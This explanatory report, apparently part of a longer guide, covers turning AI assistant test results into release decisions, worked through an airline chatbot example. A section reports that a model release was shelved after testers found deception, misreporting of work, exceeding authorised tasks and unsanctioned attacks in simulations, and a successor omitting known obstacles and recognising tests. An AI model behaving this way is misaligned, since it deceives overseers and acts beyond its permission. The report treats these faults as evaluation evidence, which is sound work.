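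But the case doesn't show how often the chatbot was wrong. The tribunal dealt with one customer, and we can't tell from its decision how many others asked about bereavement fares, how many got the same answer, or how many paid full price and never complained. Without the number of conversations, a count of incidents can rank two systems wrongly. An airline with ten known failures in 10 million conversations has one twentieth the failure rate of an airline with two in 100,000. The count also rises when a company looks harder for failures, so the airline with better monitoring may appear to have the worse assistant.

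Prevented failures are also missing. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes one bad release. The company had made five major updates to the model in about a year, but the account doesn't include how many faulty versions the same tests had stopped. The airline can recover some of this information for its own system by logging every refund the payment server refused and every draft the output check held back, then having someone confirm which would have been mistakes. The log will still omit failures prevented earlier, such as when a passenger reads a clear policy page and doesn't need to ask.

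## How test results become a release decision

The airline now has error rates, red-team findings and shadow deployment results, and someone has to decide whether passengers may use the assistant. If the airline hasn't agreed beforehand on what counts as good enough, the decision will probably depend on who attends the meeting and how close the launch date is.

### Fixing the version and the thresholds

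Test results apply only to the version that was tested. For the airline, a version includes the target model, its instructions, every filter and its threshold, the document index, the tools and their permissions, and any fallback model. The deployment checklist in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* includes archiving the model with its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, so that anyone can confirm that the released model is the one that was tested. The airline can hash its own files but can't hash a model it rents, so it can ask the provider for a dated version that won't change and run a few fixed questions every day to help detect any changes that happen anyway.

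The airline should set its thresholds before it sees any results. A team that has just measured an error rate of 2.3 percent can easily persuade itself that 2.5 percent was always acceptable. The airline can base the thresholds on the consequences of errors. If the assistant handles 100,000 refund requests a month and 0.1 percent of them end in a wrong payment of $60, the airline loses $6,000 a month, which it may be willing to accept. It also has to decide whether a threshold applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of the confidence interval. Using the upper end is stricter, and a good system can fail because the test was too small.

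For some requirements, such as "No passenger may see a stranger's booking", the only acceptable failure rate is zero, which no number of tests can prove. The airline therefore relies on the login check in the booking tool, and releases the system only if that check works on every known route to the bookings.

This condition is a hard gate, which means that a good result on another measure cannot offset a failure. Response time is different, because the airline might accept slower answers in return for fewer wrong ones. The airline should have few hard gates, because even an acceptable system can fail one by chance. If such a system has a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent gates, it passes all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Staff who often see good versions fail will start looking for reasons to make exceptions.

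The airline should also measure its present service, because its employees make mistakes too. If they give the wrong deadline in 3 percent of phone calls, rejecting an assistant that does so in 1.4 percent of chats would leave more passengers misinformed. The airline should also consider how mistakes repeat, because the assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, while different employees make different mistakes.

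### A worked example

Here are invented results for one version of the assistant. The airline decided beforehand to apply its error-rate thresholds to the upper end of the 95 percent interval.

| Measure | Threshold | Result | Uncertainty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds, no attacker (hard gate) | Below 0.1% | 0 in 3,200 tests | Up to 0.09% | Pass |
| Login check (hard gate) | Stops every attempt | Stopped 400 of 400 attempts on four routes | There may be a fifth route | Pass |
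| Daily refund limit under attack (hard gate) | Red team never exceeds $2,000 | Two methods obtained wrong refunds, but within the limit | Other methods may exist | Pass, but repair both faults |
| Wrong deadlines or amounts in answers (hard gate) | Below 2% | 14 of 1,000 answers, 1.4% | 0.8–2.3% | Fail |
| Acceptable questions left unanswered | Below 5% | 31 of 1,000, 3.1% | 2.2–4.4% | Pass |
| Claims resolved correctly, compared with staff | At most 2 points worse | 2 points better on 500 past claims | From 1 point worse to 5 better | Pass |
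| p95 latency at ten times normal traffic | At most 6 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 7.1–7.8 in five runs | Fail, but negotiable |
| Time to switch the assistant off | At most 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Slowest of five rehearsals | Pass |

The measured rate of wrong deadlines and amounts is 1.4 percent, below the 2 percent threshold, but the interval extends to 2.3 percent, so the test hasn't shown that the assistant meets the condition. A new test of about 2,100 questions would show this if it gave 1.4 percent again. The airline has to set the number of questions before the test starts. If it kept adding questions and stopped as soon as the upper end of the interval dropped below 2 percent, the assistant would have many chances to pass by luck.

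The airline could also release a more limited assistant. An ordinary program can calculate the claim deadline from the travel date and look up the amounts in the current policy, and the assistant can insert these values instead of generating them. During a snowstorm, the airline can limit the number of simultaneous chats and send other passengers to the phone queue. These changes and the two repairs create a new version, so the testers have to run the hard gates again.

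### Who decides, and how to go back

*Evaluation-driven approach* separates the recommendation from the decision. The testers recommend that the organisation proceed, proceed with conditions or do more work, and a senior owner or a board decides. Minutes or a signed form record who approved the release. The airline might give the decision to the head of customer service, who will have to deal with the complaints, instead of the project manager, whose target is the launch date.

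The approval should list the remaining risks, such as "We have no tests in Bengali". For each risk, the airline can record why it accepts the risk, who will monitor it and what would lead the airline to reconsider. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the airline accepted a risk or overlooked it.

To prepare for a rollback, the airline needs a quick way to return to the previous version or to a service without AI. The British framework suggests measuring how long a complete shutdown takes and how often staff override or reverse the system's decisions. The airline should also choose the trigger in advance, for example three confirmed wrong refunds in an hour. Restoring the old software doesn't recover money already paid out or fix wrong answers already given to passengers, so staff also need a log of what the faulty version did.

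A rollback to human service works only while enough people can still provide it. According to the framework, staff can lose skills as AI takes over their work. An airline that halves its phone staff six months after launch can still switch the assistant off, but passengers may then wait hours for an answer.

### Turning the results into one score

Some teams combine their measurements into a single number. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes software that runs tests, records costs and delays, calculates a readiness score and blocks versions that fail a gate. Each measure *m* runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight *w*:

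R = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums include only the measures available for that run. The weights depend on what the organisation cares about most:

| Priority | Task success | Policy compliance | Groundedness | Retrieval | Cost | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Risk | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Response time | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

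Dropping a missing measure can raise the score. Suppose the airline uses the risk weights, and a version scores 0.6 for policy compliance, 0.8 for cost and 0.9 for everything else. Its readiness is 0.815. If the policy check crashes and returns nothing, readiness rises to 0.665 / 0.75 = 0.887. Maiorano's software reports which measures are missing, but this only helps if someone reads the report. Counting a missing hard-gate result as a failure would be safer.

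Maiorano's main experiment had 162 runs of 60 questions each, covering two sets of questions, three OpenAI models, three sets of weights, three search depths and three random seeds. The runs tested retrieval but did not measure task success or policy compliance, so 40 percent of the intended score was missing under the risk weights.

On financial questions, with the response-time weights and five retrieved passages, the small model GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.808 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.710. Maiorano takes this as evidence that a newer model isn't automatically more ready for release. The gap comes almost entirely from groundedness, which was 0.777 for the small model and 0.387 for GPT-5.2. With the missing measures dropped, groundedness accounts for

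(0.777 − 0.387) × 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.090

of the 0.098 difference. GPT-5.2 was also much slower, with a p95 latency of 9 seconds against 4, but this hardly changed its score, even though response time had 46 percent of the remaining weight. Presumably both models met the time limit built into the score.

The small model's win therefore depends on one automated measure of groundedness. Maiorano used RAGAS, the tool that counted honest admissions of missing information as unsupported in Mohammadi's tests. The search found no relevant passage for about 43 percent of the financial questions, so a model that admitted this could have lost points. On scientific claims, where the search found a relevant passage 84 percent of the time, the two models scored 0.811 and 0.798. Maiorano offers another explanation for GPT-5.2's lower score on the financial questions, that it paraphrases more freely, and notes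 that the instructions had not been adjusted for that model. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so the result doesn't show which model would have served a customer better.

The score is also sensitive to the weights. Maiorano tried three alternative sets, and one changed the top-ranked run in all six comparisons on the retrieval questions. An airline could use such a score to choose between versions that have passed every hard gate, but it should check whether other reasonable weights would change the winner.

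### What a gate catches

Maiorano tested the policy gate separately, on customer-support and IT tickets that GPT-4.1 had to sort. The policy included a ban on asking for passwords. The unchanged system complied with the policy on 96.7 percent of 60 customer-support tickets and 93.3 percent of 60 IT tickets. After Maiorano removed important safety rules from the instructions, compliance fell to zero on both, and the gate rejected the change. Because the drops were so large, the test gives little evidence of whether the gate would catch smaller ones.

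The gate also rejected a change to how the model sorted tickets, which reduced compliance by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other. With about 60 tickets, 2 points is roughly one additional violation, which could easily be chance. Maiorano didn't test a harmless change, so the experiment measured the gate's recall but not its false positive rate. A gate that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record. A clean result wouldn't have been very informative either, since a system with no violations in 60 tickets could still break the policy about 5 percent of the time.

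In a more realistic test case from larger runs in the same study, Maiorano revised the instructions and reports that the new version responded faster on both kinds of ticket and sorted IT tickets slightly better. But judging by the compliance rates, violations rose from 42 to 141 in 1,200 sorted tickets. An airline that looked only at speed and accuracy would probably have released the revision.

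The study also shows the value of comparing a new system with a simpler one. A word-counting program trained on labelled tickets sorted 88 percent of the IT tickets correctly, while GPT-4.1, which had no such training, sorted about 40 percent correctly. Comparing only versions of the language model would not have revealed this gap.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a system that meets its test thresholds is safe, which a table of thresholds doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which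 risks are acceptable. It defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks. A safety case for an assistant that only the airline's employees use would therefore not cover its release to passengers.

The airline might claim that fraud through the assistant can cost it at most $2,000 a day. The argument for this claim needs at least three supporting statements, each with its own evidence:

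- The payment server refuses any refund beyond the daily limit. Function tests support this.
- Nobody can raise the limit through the chat window. The red team tried and failed.
- The assistant has no other way to give away anything of value. A review of its permissions supports this.

Writing out the argument for release can reveal a gap that more testing would miss. For example, the argument may state that the assistant can give away value only through the refund tool. If the assistant can also issue travel vouchers through the booking tool, that statement is false, and no test of the refund tool would show it.

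In the example discussed earlier, Clymer and colleagues argue that a developer's safeguards keep the risk of misuse below an agreed limit. They combine the red team's results with an assumption about how many attackers would persist and a plan for responding to new jailbreaks. A critic who accepts the red team's results can still reject the conclusion by disputing how many attackers would persist.

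A safety case can still mislead, because the people who write it usually want the system released. They may look for evidence for each claim and overlook evidence against it. The airline can ask someone outside the project to write the strongest argument against release, and require the project team to answer it in writing.

### A release that internal tests stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testers had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, for instance in misreporting what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised task without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

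The model had improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. The airline could face the same trade-off. If the payment server rejects a refund, a persistent assistant might try a voucher instead, raising its task success rate but breaking the rules. In a weighted score, the OpenAI model's improvement could have offset its fault, but OpenAI treated the fault as a reason not to release the model.

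This is good evidence that tests before release can stop a commercially important product. It is weaker evidence about how well OpenAI's threshold works, because the press accounts include neither the threshold nor the failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed the threshold narrowly or by a lot.

Two tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra also gave conflicting results about staying within scope. In OpenAI's own test, described earlier, Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in simulated cyber operations, where Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes continued even after the instructions ruled out every unlisted target. The institute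 ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model.

The tests used different tasks, so both results may be right. But under a rule such as "The model exceeds its scope in fewer than 1 percent of runs", Astra would have passed one test and failed the other. A threshold therefore has to specify the test as well as the number.

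OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. The new model's results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The card compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so OpenAI may have reduced the fault without eliminating it.

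The card also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests, so similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour in real use. thezvi argues that OpenAI is falling behind because tests become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. That is possible, but the scores alone can't establish it.

### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act's most detailed testing rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 9 requires testing before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An assistant that answers fare questions and pays small refunds isn't on the high-risk list. Since August 2026, however, the Act has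 required chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious.

The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for testing it before release. A deployer uses the system in its work and must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. An airline that builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own name is both its provider and its deployer. The company that made the model has separate duties. For the most capable general-purpose models, these have included evaluation and adversarial testing since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

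California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to companies that rent them. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and release a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. These measures do not include testing whether an airline's assistant gives the right deadline.

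The California law doesn't require an independent audit of each model. New York City requires deployers to get audits, but for a much narrower use. Employers there may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The airline would have to consider this rule if it used AI to screen job applicants in the city, but not for its customer assistant.

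International standards are mostly voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI's framework cites, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate shows that the organisation has the required processes, not that a particular assistant passed a test. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organisations are meant to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its deployment should proceed, but they set the thresholds themselves. NIST's newer documents on testing are still drafts.

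For the airline, ordinary liability may matter more than any of these. The tribunal in Moffatt's case applied no special AI law when it found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care. Records of thresholds, test results and repairs would give an airline some evidence of the care it had taken, though they wouldn't guarantee a different outcome.

### When to test again

*Evaluation-driven approach* recommends retesting whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes, with a new approval before release. Repeating every test after every edit would be too expensive, so the airline can match the tests to the change:

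| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New target model, or an update by its provider | All tests, including the comparison of guardrails and the validation of the judge |
| Edited instructions | Hard gates, function tests, answer quality and known attacks |
| New filter threshold | Misses and false positives at the new threshold, then a sample of complete conversations |
| New or revised policy document | Retrieval and answers on that subject, including questions about the old rule |
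| New tool or wider permissions | Function tests, red-teaming, the safety case and the isolation of the test copy |
| New language or group of passengers | Filters, answer quality and wrongful refusals for that group |
| No known change | Hard gates and a fixed sample, every month |

A threshold change is easy to check because the airline can apply the new threshold to the scores it has already recorded. Even a small edit to the instructions can have a large effect, as when Maiorano's revision more than tripled the violations. A new model needs the widest retest. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on one kind of task but got worse at staying within its limits, so testing only the improved task would have supported releasing it.

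Small changes can also add up to a large one. If the airline allows each new version to be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten versions could raise the error rate by five points without any of them failing the comparison. The airline should therefore compare every version with the fixed thresholds as well as with the previous version. Under a related rule in the EU AI Act, high-risk systems need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

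In an emergency, waiting for a full retest may do more harm than releasing an imperfect repair. If fraudsters find a way to obtain refunds, the airline can switch off automated refunds immediately, because staff can still pay valid claims by hand. Switching them on again adds risk, so the repaired version should first pass the hard gates and block the fraudsters' method.
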